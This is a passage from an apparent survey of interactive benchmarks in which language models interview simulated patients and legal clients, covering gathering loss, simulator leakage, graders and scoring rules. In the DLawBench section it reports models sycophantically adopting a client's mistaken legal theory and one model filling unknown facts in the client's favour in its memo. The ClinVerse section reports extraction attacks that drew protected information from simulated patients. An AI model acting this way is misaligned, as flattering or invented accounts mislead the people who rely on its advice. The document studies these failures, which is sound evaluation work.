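The model must also decide when to stop gathering information and answer. *The Curious Language Model* (2025) proposes that a model answer if it is confident enough, and otherwise take the action that should reduce its uncertainty most. Models often answer too soon, a fault that doctors call premature closure. Static questions can detect part of this problem. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from 500 MedQA questions. Five leading models still picked a wrong option 55% to 81% of the time, though they had no way to ask for more information.

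*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) comes closer by giving the model a case in pieces, so the model controls only when it answers. Asking for the diagnosis only at the end restored accuracy almost to the level the models reached when given the whole case at once. Early laboratory results tended to trigger premature answers. Huang and colleagues found a related error in logic problems, where models that needed two more facts underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it.

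Finally, some interactive tests require the model to weigh the value of a fact against the cost of getting it. *EvoClinician* (2026) expresses this as information gain divided by cost. By that measure, a $20 blood test that provides 0.3 bits of information scores much higher than a $1,000 scan that provides 0.6 bits.

### What the model learns without asking

The makers of an interactive test have to decide how much the simulated person volunteers. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) tells its simulated patient to answer only the question asked and offer no further clinical facts. This keeps the patient from revealing the whole case at once, but it can also make the interview harder than a real one, because some real patients arrive with a list of worries. *TeleMedBench* (2026) gives its simulated patient a list of concerns to raise during the consultation.

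The simulated patient's behavior can raise or lower the score of the model under test. In *MedKGEval* (2025), a separate controlling program keeps the patient's statements consistent with medical facts. Without this program, the patient drifted into generic talk, and the doctor model, DeepSeek-R1, scored significantly lower on both diagnosis and history-taking. Scores from two tests with different simulated patients are therefore not directly comparable, even if the cases are the same.

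Simulated patients can also reveal information they should withhold. In ClinVerse, Chen and colleagues sent their simulated patients 600 requests that tried to extract the diagnosis, test results or full record. A single model that held the whole record revealed protected information in 47.2% of its replies. The rate fell to 5.7% when the patient model could see only what a patient would know and also checked each reply before sending it.

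The opening text can also reveal a lot about the answer. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, studied cases from emergency admissions. Many benchmarks have a language model write the opening summary from hospital notes, which doctors finished after they knew the diagnosis. Four models diagnosed 39.7% of patients correctly from such summaries and 25.4% from a reconstruction of what the hospital knew when the patients arrived. Deleting disease names did not close the gap, because other revealing details remained.

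Hindsight may not explain the whole difference, because the reconstruction lacks the history that a doctor would have taken at the bedside. Zhu and colleagues therefore call the difference an upper bound on the effect of hindsight. Six agents that could order tests scored 7.2 points higher with the summaries, but their ranking hardly changed, so the flaw inflates absolute scores more than it distorts comparisons between models.

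### Vague requests and missing results

A model may order "blood work" without specifying the tests. Releasing every blood result rewards vague orders, but refusing may penalise wording that a hospital laboratory would have asked the doctor to clarify. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) refuses such orders, so the model must name the test. Yue and colleagues restrict their judge's replies to yes, no, both or irrelevant, which prevents it from revealing too much but leaves no room for a nuanced answer. *DynamicDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a set of 71 neurological cases with videos of the patients, uses a language model to match each order to a fixed chart. In a check of 100 orders, the matching model handled 95 correctly, released too much for three and missed a result for two.

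The model may also order a test that the real doctors never ran. The reply "not available" is truthful, but the model can infer from it that the doctors saw no reason to run the test. Nori and colleagues dropped that reply for this reason. Chen and colleagues measured the effect in ClinVerse, where a small trained model normally predicts the missing result. When ClinVerse returned nothing instead, accuracy on the broad type of disease rose from 35.6% to 39.2%, but accuracy on the specific disease barely changed.

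Invented results can also distort a test's findings. In *DynamicDx*, people or a language model, knowing the diagnosis, filled gaps in the charts with values that fit the patient's condition. Video of the patient raised accuracy by 14.9 points on average, but by only 10.1 points when the team neutralized the invented values.

Zhu and colleagues tested five simulators of laboratory results. They found that telling a simulator the diagnosis changed how well a statistical classifier could recover it from the simulated results by at most 1.4 points. A larger problem was that general-purpose models invented bland results, which by one measure kept only 16% to 32% of the diagnostic signal in real results, compared with 72% for a model trained for the task. The models tested were fairly small and open, and stronger ones may do better.

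### Turn limits and prices

A turn limit stops a model from working through every possible question, but a tight one can cut off a sensible interview. Schmidgall and colleagues varied the limit in AgentClinic, normally 20 exchanges, and the same model's accuracy changed a great deal:

| Exchanges allowed | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 25% | 38% | 52% | 48% | 43% |

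Part of the loss at 10 exchanges came from interviews that ended without a diagnosis. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that the decline at 25 and 30 exchanges occurred because the model struggled with the longer transcripts. Current models handle long text much better than those of 2024, so this decline may no longer occur.

The number of questions allowed per turn also matters. Huang and colleagues found that models often gathered more of the information they needed when they spread a fixed number of questions over several turns, because a later question can build on an earlier reply.

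If tests are free, a model loses nothing by ordering all of them. Nori and colleagues charge $300 for a doctor's visit and take test prices from an American health system's published list. A run of questions counts as one visit, which ends when the model orders a test. Thirty questions in a row therefore cost the same as one, but a follow-up question after a blood test costs another $300. This scheme favors a model that asks all its questions before ordering any tests. Dollar amounts are also only a rough measure of pain, delay and risk.

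### Marking the answer or the process

The simplest way to mark an interactive test is to check the final answer, but a model can get that right without gathering much information. Huang and colleagues gave a mid-sized model only the opening information from MediQ cases, and it still answered roughly 60% to 70% of them correctly. When Yue and colleagues ran the same kind of check on their logic puzzles, all six models scored 0% without asking questions, so any success on these puzzles depends on the interaction.

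A system can also reach a correct answer through an unacceptable process. In *clinicare bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and Xue tested 16 systems on 750 real patient cases and found that up to one in five correct verdicts rested on an investigation prohibited for that case.

Marking the process requires a standard for a good process. Huang and colleagues record whether the model gathered enough facts to determine the answer, regardless of the answer it gave. This works well in logic puzzles, where the rules determine which facts are enough. Medicine rarely has such rules, so DynamicDx takes the decisive results from the original case report and counts how many the model obtained. A model that reached the diagnosis by another sound method could lose marks.

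### Checking a model grader

When a language model marks the answers, the usual check is to have people mark a sample as well and compare the two sets of marks. Raw agreement can mislead. If a grader and a doctor each pass 80% of answers, they will agree 68% of the time by luck alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

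If the two agree on 90% of answers, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69. If each had passed half the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

Nori and colleagues compared their grader with doctors on 112 diagnoses. Agreement (kappa) was 0.70 for diagnoses by an AI system and 0.87 for diagnoses by people. The grader and the doctors disagreed only five times in all, and in four of those cases the doctors thought the grader had been too strict.

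DynamicDx has three grades (accurate, partial and not accurate), so it measures agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between neighbouring grades as smaller than one between accurate and not accurate. Human reviewers agreed with 91.5% of the grades on 71 consultations, and the weighted kappa was 0.947. GPT-5.6 Luna conducted all 71 consultations, so the check cannot show whether the grader grades other models' answers equally well. Hx2Dx Arena has a related weakness because Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite plays the patient, marks the diagnoses and is also one of the seven models under test.

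### Scoring by fixed rules

In ClinVerse, Chen and colleagues compute three scores from the hidden case file and a log of what the tested model uncovered, without using a model grader.

One measure is the weighted share of the patient's undisclosed facts that the model drew out. Key facts have a weight of 3, supporting facts 2 and background facts 1. For the sleepless woman, hopelessness and loss of interest in work might each have a weight of 3, her weight loss and nightly wine 2 each, and the facts that she takes no medicines and has no past illness 1 each, for a total of 12. A model that learned about her hopelessness, her weight loss and that she takes no medicines would score 6 out of 12, or 50%.

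Another measure is the share of the recorded test results that the model obtained, with a separate figure for abnormal results. Asking for the same test twice does not raise the score.

The last is the diagnosis, which the model gives as a code from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. The rules check whether the code falls in the right group of related diseases and whether its first three characters are right. If the record has F32 (a depressive episode) and the model answers F33 (recurrent depression), it gets the group right but not the specific disease.

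These rules give the same transcript the same score every time and cost almost nothing to run. They also reveal differences between models that don't show up in the diagnosis alone. Two medical models, Lingshu-32B and Baichuan-M2-32B, found the right disease group in 28.2% and 29.4% of cases. But Lingshu had obtained only 0.6% of the recorded test results, compared with 56.3% for Baichuan, so it was relying almost entirely on the patient's account and its prior knowledge.

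Fixed rules have other flaws. A model that orders every test gets full marks for coverage, because the rules don't penalize unnecessary orders. The rules also give no credit for an answer that is partly right but has a different code. In one case the recorded diagnosis was sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and Qwen3-32B answered with gallstones and infection in the bile duct. It got no credit, though a doctor might well have given some, since an infected bile duct is a common cause of sepsis.

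## The same medical case given whole or uncovered by questions

A model can get an interactive case wrong because it lacks the medical knowledge or because it never finds the facts it needs. Also testing it on the same case given whole helps to tell these causes apart. A model's gathering loss is its accuracy with the whole case minus its accuracy when it must uncover the case by asking questions. A model that correctly diagnoses 80% of cases from the full file and 50% by asking questions has a gathering loss of 30 percentage points.

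Comparing a model's scores on the two versions of a case is fair only if both contain the same facts and are marked the same way. CRAFT-MD (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) was an early comparison of this kind. According to *MTDiag* (2026), models that were nearly perfect on static benchmarks did much worse when they had to get the facts by questioning a patient.

### One thousand journal cases in two forms

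Hx2Dx Arena uses *New England Journal of Medicine* reports from September 1992 to June 2026. Ravenda and colleagues left out patients who could not speak for themselves when they arrived, such as those on a ventilator. In the interactive form, the model gets one opening sentence and 50 turns for questioning the scripted patient and requesting results from the registry. The registry lists any test missing from the original report as unavailable.

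In the static form, a single prompt contains the opening sentence, the patient's entire script and every recorded result, including the images, but not the diagnosis or the report's discussion of it. The same grader marks answers in both forms as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and partly correct answers count as successes in the accuracy figures.

| Model | Whole case | Own questions | Gathering loss (points) |
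|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 36.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 25.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 36.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 34.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 34.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 29.4 |

Every model solved at least about 250 fewer of the 1,000 cases when it had to ask for the information than when it was given the whole case. GPT-6 Luna ranked first with the whole case but third when it had to ask, behind GLM 5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Anyone using the static scores to choose a model for taking patients' histories would therefore have picked the wrong one.

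Gemma lost fewer points than GPT-6 Luna, but it started much lower. It kept 47% of its whole-case accuracy, while GPT-6 Luna kept 56% and GLM kept 68%. As a share of whole-case accuracy, the small models lost the most.

The length of the interview explains little of this. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma both used nearly all 50 turns, yet GPT-6 Luna got almost twice as many cases right. For most models, interviews that ended in a wrong diagnosis were slightly longer than successful ones and included about one more test. Ravenda and colleagues conclude that the value of the questions and tests matters more than their number. GLM's results complicate that conclusion, because it was the most accurate interviewer and also ordered far more tests than any other model. Hx2Dx Arena has no penalty for ordering tests, and GLM's lead might have been smaller if it did. GPT-6 Luna's loss may also be partly due to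 the turn limit, which forces a diagnosis at turn 50.

Accuracy in the interviews also varied by specialty. The seven models averaged 26.9% on the 55 lung cases, where the decisive evidence often comes from a scan, a breathing test or the patient's exposure to dust or chemicals at work. They averaged 51.6% on 35 hormone cases, where the complaint leads more directly to a particular blood test. The groups are small, so the exact figures are unreliable.

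### Diagnosing from the best interviewer's conversation

To find out how much of the loss comes from poor questioning, Ravenda and colleagues had all the models diagnose from the same interviews. They took GLM's conversation for each case, removed its final diagnosis and inserted the rest into another model's context, as though that model had conducted the interview. The second model then had to commit to a diagnosis. Its context included GLM's questions, the patient's answers, the test results, the images and GLM's written interpretations of the images, but not GLM's private reasoning.

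The share of the gathering loss that a model recovers this way is:

share recovered = (accuracy from GLM's interview − accuracy from its own interview) / gathering loss

Llama 4 Scout rose from 23.6% to 48.0%, a gain of 24.4 points out of a loss of 34.3, so it recovered 71%.

| Model | Accuracy from GLM's interviews | Points recovered | Share of loss recovered | Points still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
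| Llama 4 Scout | 48.0% | 24.4 | 71% | 9.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 45.9% | 24.0 | 70% | 10.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.9% | 19.2 | 65% | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 52.2% | 13.7 | 38% | 22.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 56.3% | 8.9 | 24% | 27.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54.1% | 3.8 | 15% | 21.0 |

Ravenda and colleagues conclude from the experiment that most of the loss comes from gathering evidence rather than interpreting it. The small models' results fit that conclusion. For GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek, however, better questions from GLM recover a quarter of the loss or less, so the rest needs another explanation.

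One possibility is that GLM also missed decisive facts. GLM itself lost 25.3 points, and GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek and GLM all score between 54% and 57% on its interviews, as one would expect if the interviews limited their accuracy. The remaining loss would then still come from gathering facts, though the experiment does not show this directly. Another possibility is that models diagnose less accurately from a long conversation than from an organized file containing the same facts. Putting the facts from GLM's interviews into the static file's format would distinguish the two explanations, but the transfer experiment did not do this.

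MeDxBench, the set of 4,421 cases that Sanghvi and colleagues used to test their questioning system, provides some indirect evidence. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by about two points when a second program rewrote the conversation as a case summary before each diagnosis. That gain is small beside the 27.6 points GPT-6 Luna was still missing, so missing facts are probably the main cause for the strong models as well. But GPT-4o is much older than GPT-6 Luna, and the two were tested on different cases.

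The small models' recovery is probably overstated, because GLM's interviews gave Llama and Ministral both better evidence and hints about what it meant. A request for a biopsy of the artery at the temple, for example, points to giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries, as GLM's suspected diagnosis. GLM's readings of the images also help a model that reads images badly.

### Why the loss may not be all gathering

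The whole file contains results of tests that a good interviewer might never have ordered. A doctor orders a biopsy after suspecting a disease, but a model given the whole file can read the biopsy report without suspecting anything. Ravenda and colleagues acknowledge that some results may point to the diagnosis on their own. The whole-case score is therefore an upper bound that even an excellent interviewer may not reach.

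It also makes gathering information hard to separate from inference. A model that doesn't consider a disease won't request the test that confirms it, and the subtraction counts this failure of inference as a failure to gather information. Even choosing a question for its expected information gain requires a reasonable list of possible diagnoses. *DiagTrace* (2026) avoids this problem by giving the model the correct diagnosis and testing whether it can uncover the supporting evidence through questions and tests. A poor result then can't come from pursuing the wrong disease, but the setup is unrealistic because doctors don't start with the correct diagnosis.

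Contamination could also widen the gap. The cases cover more than three decades of a famous journal, so a model may have read some of them in training. It would be much more likely to recognize one from the complete file than from a single sentence about age, sex and complaint. Sanghvi and colleagues suspect this in their own results. On their cases from published reports in the PubMed database, GPT-4o correctly diagnosed 92.0% when given all the information and 60.9% when it had to ask questions, a loss of 31.1 points. Its loss averaged 16.9 points across their other four sources. Comparing each model's scores on Hx2Dx cases from before and after its training would show whether memorization also inflates the static scores on that test.

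Counting partly correct answers as right matters most for the weak models. A partly correct answer names the right type of disease or mechanism but not the specific diagnosis. Ravenda and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that such an answer would usually send the patient to the right specialist, and that the exact diagnosis often depends on a biopsy or genetic test late in the investigation. If partly correct answers are marked wrong, interview accuracy falls from 54.4% to 36.6% for GLM, from 47.4% to 27.6% for GPT-6 Luna, and from 25.7% to 6.2% for Gemma. The order of the four best models stays the same. The accuracy a small model recovers by using GLM's interviews may therefore come largely from naming the right kind of disease.

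No doctors worked through the cases in either form. A doctor would surely also lose accuracy when given one sentence and 50 turns instead of a finished case report, and without knowing how much, we can't tell how much of a 25-point loss is due to the models rather than the difficulty of the task. The seven models also do not include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model.

### A similar loss on more ordinary cases

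*Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Long, Bao and Wei, 2026) used a wider mix of cases than the *New England Journal of Medicine*, whose cases tend to be rare or unusual. It took 200 cases each from medical exams, dermatology, difficult journal reports, rare diseases and hospital records. A language model broke each case into single facts, some held by a simulated patient and the rest by a program that reports test results. The model under test had 16 turns. Diagnosing from the full list of facts was about as accurate as diagnosing from the original text, so the conversion lost little evidence.

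Averaged over ten models and all five sources, accuracy was about 53% with the whole case and 33% when the models had to ask. The 20-point fall means that the models lost more than a third of their correct diagnoses. GPT-5, the strongest of them, lost 24 points on average, and its loss depended on the kind of case:

| Source of cases | GPT-5, whole case | GPT-5, own questions |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | 97.5% | 78.0% |
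| Dermatology | 93.5% | 75.0% |
| Hospital records | 64.0% | 47.0% |
| Difficult journal reports | 75.0% | 47.0% |
| Rare diseases | 75.0% | 37.0% |

Long and colleagues also recorded the share of each case's facts that a model uncovered. Models that uncovered more generally diagnosed better, with large exceptions. On the exam cases, GPT-5 uncovered 31.3% of the facts and diagnosed 78.0% of patients correctly. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, uncovered 47.8% of the facts and diagnosed 57.5% correctly. GPT-5 needed less evidence to diagnose correctly, and many of the facts Llama collected were presumably of little use.

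Another experiment split the work between two models. When the small Qwen2.5-7B asked the questions and GPT-5-mini made the diagnosis, average accuracy was 58.2%, compared with 51.5% when GPT-5-mini did both jobs. This supports the finding in Hx2Dx Arena that a good diagnostician may be a poor interviewer. When GPT-5-mini asked the questions and Qwen made the diagnosis, accuracy was 27.1%, about the same as the 26.6% for Qwen alone.

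Ministral, a model of similar size to Qwen, gained 24 points from GLM's interviews. The two experiments differ in several ways, and in the reverse pairing Qwen also decided what evidence was still missing and when there was enough. Still, the comparison is a reason to doubt that better questions alone can make up for a weak model. GLM's visible line of questioning and its readings of the images may explain part of Ministral's gain.

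### Which facts the models miss

Ling tracked a model's requests in 181 cases, all of which the model had already diagnosed correctly from the complete file. The model then saw all the facts again, without the diagnosis, and ranked the most useful ones. It correctly diagnosed 73.5% of the cases when given only the opening description and its three top-ranked facts, compared with 33.1% when it made three requests of its own.

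Part of that 40-point gap came from wasted requests, since three requests produced only 2.09 new facts on average. When Ling cut the ranked list to the number of facts the model had found in each case, accuracy was still 63.0%. About 30 points of the gap therefore came from which facts the model had, not how many. In 64.6% of cases, the model did not find the top-ranked fact in six requests.

In one case, a 60-year-old man had been short of breath for a year. After three requests, the model had been told that exertion made it worse and that he had no fever, chest pain, wheeze or cough. The most useful facts were a characteristic pattern of calcium in his lymph nodes and his long exposure to silica dust, which together suggest silicosis, a lung disease caused by the dust. Ling also added the most useful missing fact to cases that the model was getting wrong. In 33 such cases, this corrected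 the diagnosis 38.8 percentage points more often than adding a comparable but less useful fact, which is direct evidence that a missing fact caused many of the errors.

The ranked list is an unfair target for an interviewer, because the model made it after seeing every result. The silica exposure would be easy to pick out once the scan had suggested silicosis.

Ling's simulator also seems to have caused some of the failures, because it matched each request to a fact by comparing words. In one case, a young man had a painful, swollen ring finger because another player's jersey had caught it and torn a tendon. When the model asked about the finger's range of motion, the simulator returned a finding of tenderness that the model already had, instead of the recorded fact that he could not bend the fingertip. When the model asked about any injury, the simulator found no match, although the file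 described the jersey. When the model asked for a blood count, the simulator returned his blood pressure. The model diagnosed an infected joint, although it had asked for both of the facts that would have corrected it.

Letting the model choose from a menu does not rule out this problem, because its choices went through the same word matching. In a lupus case, the model chose a skin examination three times and got nothing, though the file recorded a butterfly-shaped rash. The 33.1% therefore reflects the simulator's mistakes as well as the model's choices. It is also unclear which model the figure describes, because the main text names GPT-5.5 as the model under test, while the more detailed appendix names DeepSeek V3.2 and lists GPT-5.5 as the grader.

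Models depend on a few decisive facts even without an interview. Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026), in *CLExEval*, had clinicians rank the clues in 40 rare cases and remove them in steps. They first deleted the name of the disease, then the strongest clue, then the two strongest, and finally removed most of the telling details or made them vague. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 95.0% on the original narratives to 32.5% on the last version. HuatuoGPT-o1, a small medical model, fell from 77.5% to 22.5%. The starting scores are inflated because the original narratives named the disease. Even so, the result helps explain how an interviewer can collect many facts and still fail if it misses the two or three that matter.

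Ajmal M. and colleagues also found that model graders can be lenient. Even when given the correct diagnosis, GPT-4o-mini passed 47.9% of 142 answers that experts had failed on at least one criterion. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, the grader in Hx2Dx Arena, is newer and may be stricter. If it passes some wrong answers, the true gathering loss is larger than the measured one, because interviews produce more wrong answers than whole cases do. If a grader accepted a tenth of wrong answers in both forms, a true loss of 30 points would be measured as 27.

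### Whether newer models narrow the gap

Ravenda, Long, Sanghvi, Ling and their colleagues used different cases, patients and turn limits, but every model they tested both ways was less accurate on average when it had to ask for the facts than when it was given the whole case. The size of the drop varies too much between benchmarks for a simple comparison of old and new models.

Newer models are getting better at interviews. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 cases written by clinicians, in which the models could question a simulated patient and order tests. GPT-4o diagnosed 66.4% of cases correctly, GPT-5.4 80.2% and GPT-6 Astra 87.4%, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first at 90.7%. These scores are far above GLM's 54.4% in Hx2Dx Arena, but the clinicians built many of the cases from lists of symptoms associated with each disease, so the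 cases may be easier than those from journals. Correct diagnoses also did not always come from thorough interviews. Claude Opus 5 asked every required question, took every required action and got the diagnosis right in only 29.4% of cases.

KlinikeBench also has a static form, on which GPT-5.4 scored 12.9 points lower than in conversation. The static form contains only the intake notes (the complaint, history, medicines and allergies), while the conversation can also reveal test results, so this difference is not a negative gathering loss. DeepSeek V4 Pro, by contrast, was 34.5 points less accurate in conversation. Poor questioning does not seem to be the reason, since it raised 87.8% of the topics that the clinicians considered essential, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.4, but diagnosed only 29.4% of the patients. It completed all the required actions in only 13.8% of cases, so it may have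 had trouble operating the simulated clinic's software.

Studies that gave models the same facts in both forms found mixed results. On MeDxBench, GPT-4o lost 19.7 points when it had to ask for the facts, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 17.8 and Grok-4.1 lost 13.5. In Ling's preliminary comparison of ten models, GPT-5.5 fell from 96.4% to 75.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 98.8% to 84.9%, while Grok 4.6 fell only from 85.9% to 78.3%. That comparison used fewer than 100 cases per model, all chosen because the model could solve them with the complete file. On Hx2Dx Arena, the model with the highest whole-case score lost the most points.

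Changing how a model asks questions can narrow the gap without changing the model. Sanghvi and colleagues built a system that asks for age and sex first, summarizes the conversation, lists the missing evidence and waits until the tenth turn to ask questions that distinguish between its leading diagnoses. With an earlier version of the system, GPT-4o scored 52.8% when these questions began at turn ten and 34.7% when they began at turn two, probably because the model was testing weak early guesses. The full system raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 47.1% to 57.4%, closing 52.3% of the gap to its whole-case score of 66.8%. It closed only about 17% of the gap for Grok-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, but the team had designed it around GPT-4o and did not adjust it for the other two.

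## Interviewing a legal client whose account is incomplete or wrong

The simulated patients in the medical tests often hold facts back but usually describe their symptoms accurately. Legal clients can also be mistaken. They see a dispute from one side, often arrive with a theory about the law, and leave out documents they don't know are relevant. At a first consultation, a lawyer has to find the missing facts, test what the client believes, and work out from this what the client can realistically claim.

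*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese factory worker who had an accident at work in July 2009. On the day the worker left hospital, the worker and the factory signed a settlement for 4,000 yuan. The worker believes that the agreement is invalid because the factory applied pressure, and that the factory owes the rest of the legal benefits. The appeal court revoked the agreement as grossly unfair rather than treating it as invalid. When the worker signed, the factory had applied for official recognition of the injury only the day before, without the worker's knowledge, and nobody had yet assessed the lasting disability. The worker still had to claim the benefits separately.

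A lawyer who accepts the worker's theory will ask about threats instead of asking for the dates of the agreement, the application and the disability assessment, which would test the theory. In one run, Olmo 3 32B Think accepted the theory, missed the order of events and reported the settlement as 40,000 yuan.

### Each fact written twice

DLawBench contains 461 cases, 264 from Chinese law and 197 from American law, all built from published court opinions. A language model drafted each case, and 25 legally trained annotators corrected the drafts against the opinions. The client is a party whose position the court at least partly rejected, usually the one who had sued or appealed.

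The annotators wrote each fact once as the client believes it, in everyday words, and once as the court found it. They wrote 5,532 of these pairs, about 12 per case. In 3,800 of them, the court corrected, narrowed or declined to accept the client's version. The guidelines required that a lawyer be able to discover each mistake by asking about something else the client knows, such as a date or a payment.

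Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the client. It sees only the client's versions, and its instructions are to believe all of them. The model under test plays the lawyer and starts with the client's opening statement and the name of the legal system. It can send the client up to ten messages and must then write a legal memo. Each case runs four times, with the same facts and a different manner:

- A cooperative client is calm and organized and supplies what the lawyer asks for.
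- A dependent client is anxious, defers to the lawyer and wanders off the subject.
- A withdrawn client distrusts the lawyer, gives very short answers and dodges sensitive questions.
- An adversarial client is blunt, insists on their own view and resents challenges.

### Five measures and the main scores

Three language models mark the conversation and the memo, except that no model marks a product of its own company. They produce five scores between 0 and 1:

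- Fact coverage is the share of the case's facts that the memo discusses, whether in the client's version or the court's.
- Inquiry is the share of the questions and checks listed by experts that the model carried out.
- Fact resolution is the share of all the facts that the memo treats in line with the court's findings. The memo must keep the undisputed facts and correct or qualify the mistaken ones.
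- Issue resolution is the share of the legal points listed by experts that the memo addresses.
- Fidelity is the share of the memo's claims that have support in the conversation or the case material.

The headline score for legal reasoning is the average of fact resolution and issue resolution.

| Model | Fact coverage | Inquiry | Fact resolution | Issue resolution | Legal reasoning | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
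| GPT-5.5 | 0.837 | 0.576 | 0.583 | 0.541 | 0.562 | 0.934 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.732 | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.425 | 0.472 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.730 | 0.355 | 0.531 | 0.348 | 0.440 | 0.873 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.766 | 0.360 | 0.504 | 0.331 | 0.418 | 0.884 |
| LegalOne 8B | 0.202 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.050 | 0.076 | 0.268 |

GPT-5.5 ranked first among 26 models, all released before June 2026. Its scores correspond to discussing 10 facts in a 12-fact case and treating 7 correctly. LegalOne, a small model built for legal work, ranked last.

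The inquiry score probably understates how well the models question clients, because some of the expected steps are impossible in a conversation. In an American case about a woman whose husband abducted their three daughters while the police failed to enforce a restraining order, the expected steps include subpoenaing phone records and questioning the police officers under oath. Those in a Chinese inheritance case include asking whether the will is the original and who found it, which a client can answer. GPT-5.5 scored 0.635 on inquiry in the Chinese cases and 0.518 in the American ones, though the cases differ in other ways too.

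### Accepting the client's theory

One client claimed that their employer had underpaid their year-end bonus by treating them as an accountant instead of a deputy finance manager. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about the contract, salary records, job changes and an earlier arbitration. Its memo covered 95% of the facts, and all of its claims were supported. But the memo scored only 0.10 on fact resolution and zero on issue resolution.

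Like the client, the memo treated the dispute as one about unpaid wages and an unauthorized change of position. It treated a pay slip entry as strong evidence of a debt. It should have first addressed whether any contract or policy entitled the client to a bonus, whether the amount depended on the job title, and whether a related company that later employed the client was a separate employer. The client's claim would probably fail on those points.

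Zhang and colleagues call this failure sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what its user believes. They look for it in memos that cover many facts but resolve few of them. However, a model that misjudged the law for other reasons would show the same pattern. To prove that the client's framing caused the error, the team would need to give the model the same facts in neutral words and see whether it still made it.

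### Deferential and withdrawn clients

The models gathered less information from dependent and withdrawn clients than from cooperative ones, and their legal reasoning was worse. Their scores with adversarial clients were much closer to their scores with cooperative ones, perhaps because clients who argue also reveal a lot. Zhang and colleagues call the result a paradox because hesitant clients need guidance most.

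Some of the drop comes from the test's design. A withdrawn client reveals less per answer and a dependent one uses up turns on side issues, so a human lawyer limited to ten messages would probably also do worse with these clients. No lawyers conducted the interviews, so the size of that effect is unknown.

A model can still be at fault for how it handles missing facts. In another case, a withdrawn client complained that an online post about suspected child abuse had violated a child's privacy and reputation. The client avoided saying whether the post masked the child's face or gave identifying details, and whether the authorities had confirmed the abuse. Kimi K2.6 filled these gaps in the client's favor. In its memo, it described a recognizable face and a real name and treated the abuse report as fabricated. A careful lawyer would have listed these points as unknown and explained how the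 claim depended on them.

### Why the low scores are hard to interpret

Annotators with legal training read unlabeled excerpts from DLawBench conversations and identified the client's manner correctly 96.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The four manners are therefore easy to tell apart, though this does not show that real clients behave that way. Ten legal experts checked 422 of the markers' decisions on inquiry and issue resolution, and the markers agreed with the experts' majority on 95.5% of them. The experts did not check fact resolution or fidelity.

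DLawBench did not test any model on writing a memo from the full court record, so a gathering loss cannot be calculated and the low scores cannot be attributed to interaction alone. GPT-5.5 might have scored well below 1 even with every fact, because the memo must match the points that the annotators took from the court's opinion.

The court's opinion is also a strict standard for judging a first consultation. In the restraining-order case, the test counts the woman's belief that she had a right to police enforcement as a mistake, because the Supreme Court rejected it. But a federal appeals court had ruled in her favor, so a good lawyer could have agreed with her at the outset. Contamination, by contrast, could raise scores.

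### The same consultation with and without the decisive facts

*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the control that DLawBench lacks. The team first measured what people without legal training leave out. Sixteen Chinese undergraduates, half of them law students, read real civil cases for two minutes each and then described them from memory, as if they were the person suing. The law students mentioned 86.6% of the facts that decided the judgments, and the others mentioned 68.1% in messages almost as long. Real clients know their own disputes far better than these students knew the cases, so the percentages may not apply to them.

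The benchmark uses 432 Chinese civil judgments. For each, the team wrote one complete consultation and another with the same number of turns that omits the decisive facts. Models predicted whether the court supported, partly supported or dismissed each of the client's claims. They did this from the complete consultation, from the incomplete one, and from the incomplete one after asking a simulated client up to three questions.

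The score is a weighted kappa between the model's predictions and the court's decisions. It penalizes confusing "supported" with "dismissed" four times as heavily as confusing either with "partly supported".

| Model | Incomplete account | After asking questions | Complete account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |
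| GLM 5.3 | 0.382 | 0.436 | 0.553 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.381 | 0.369 | 0.518 |

Claude Opus 5's score fell by 0.215 when the decisive facts were missing, and asking questions recovered 0.087 of that, or 40%. Across all ten models, scores after questioning were on average 23.84% below scores with the complete account. Even with the complete account, no model scored above 0.646, which suggests that some of the difficulty in DLawBench is legal and unrelated to interviewing.

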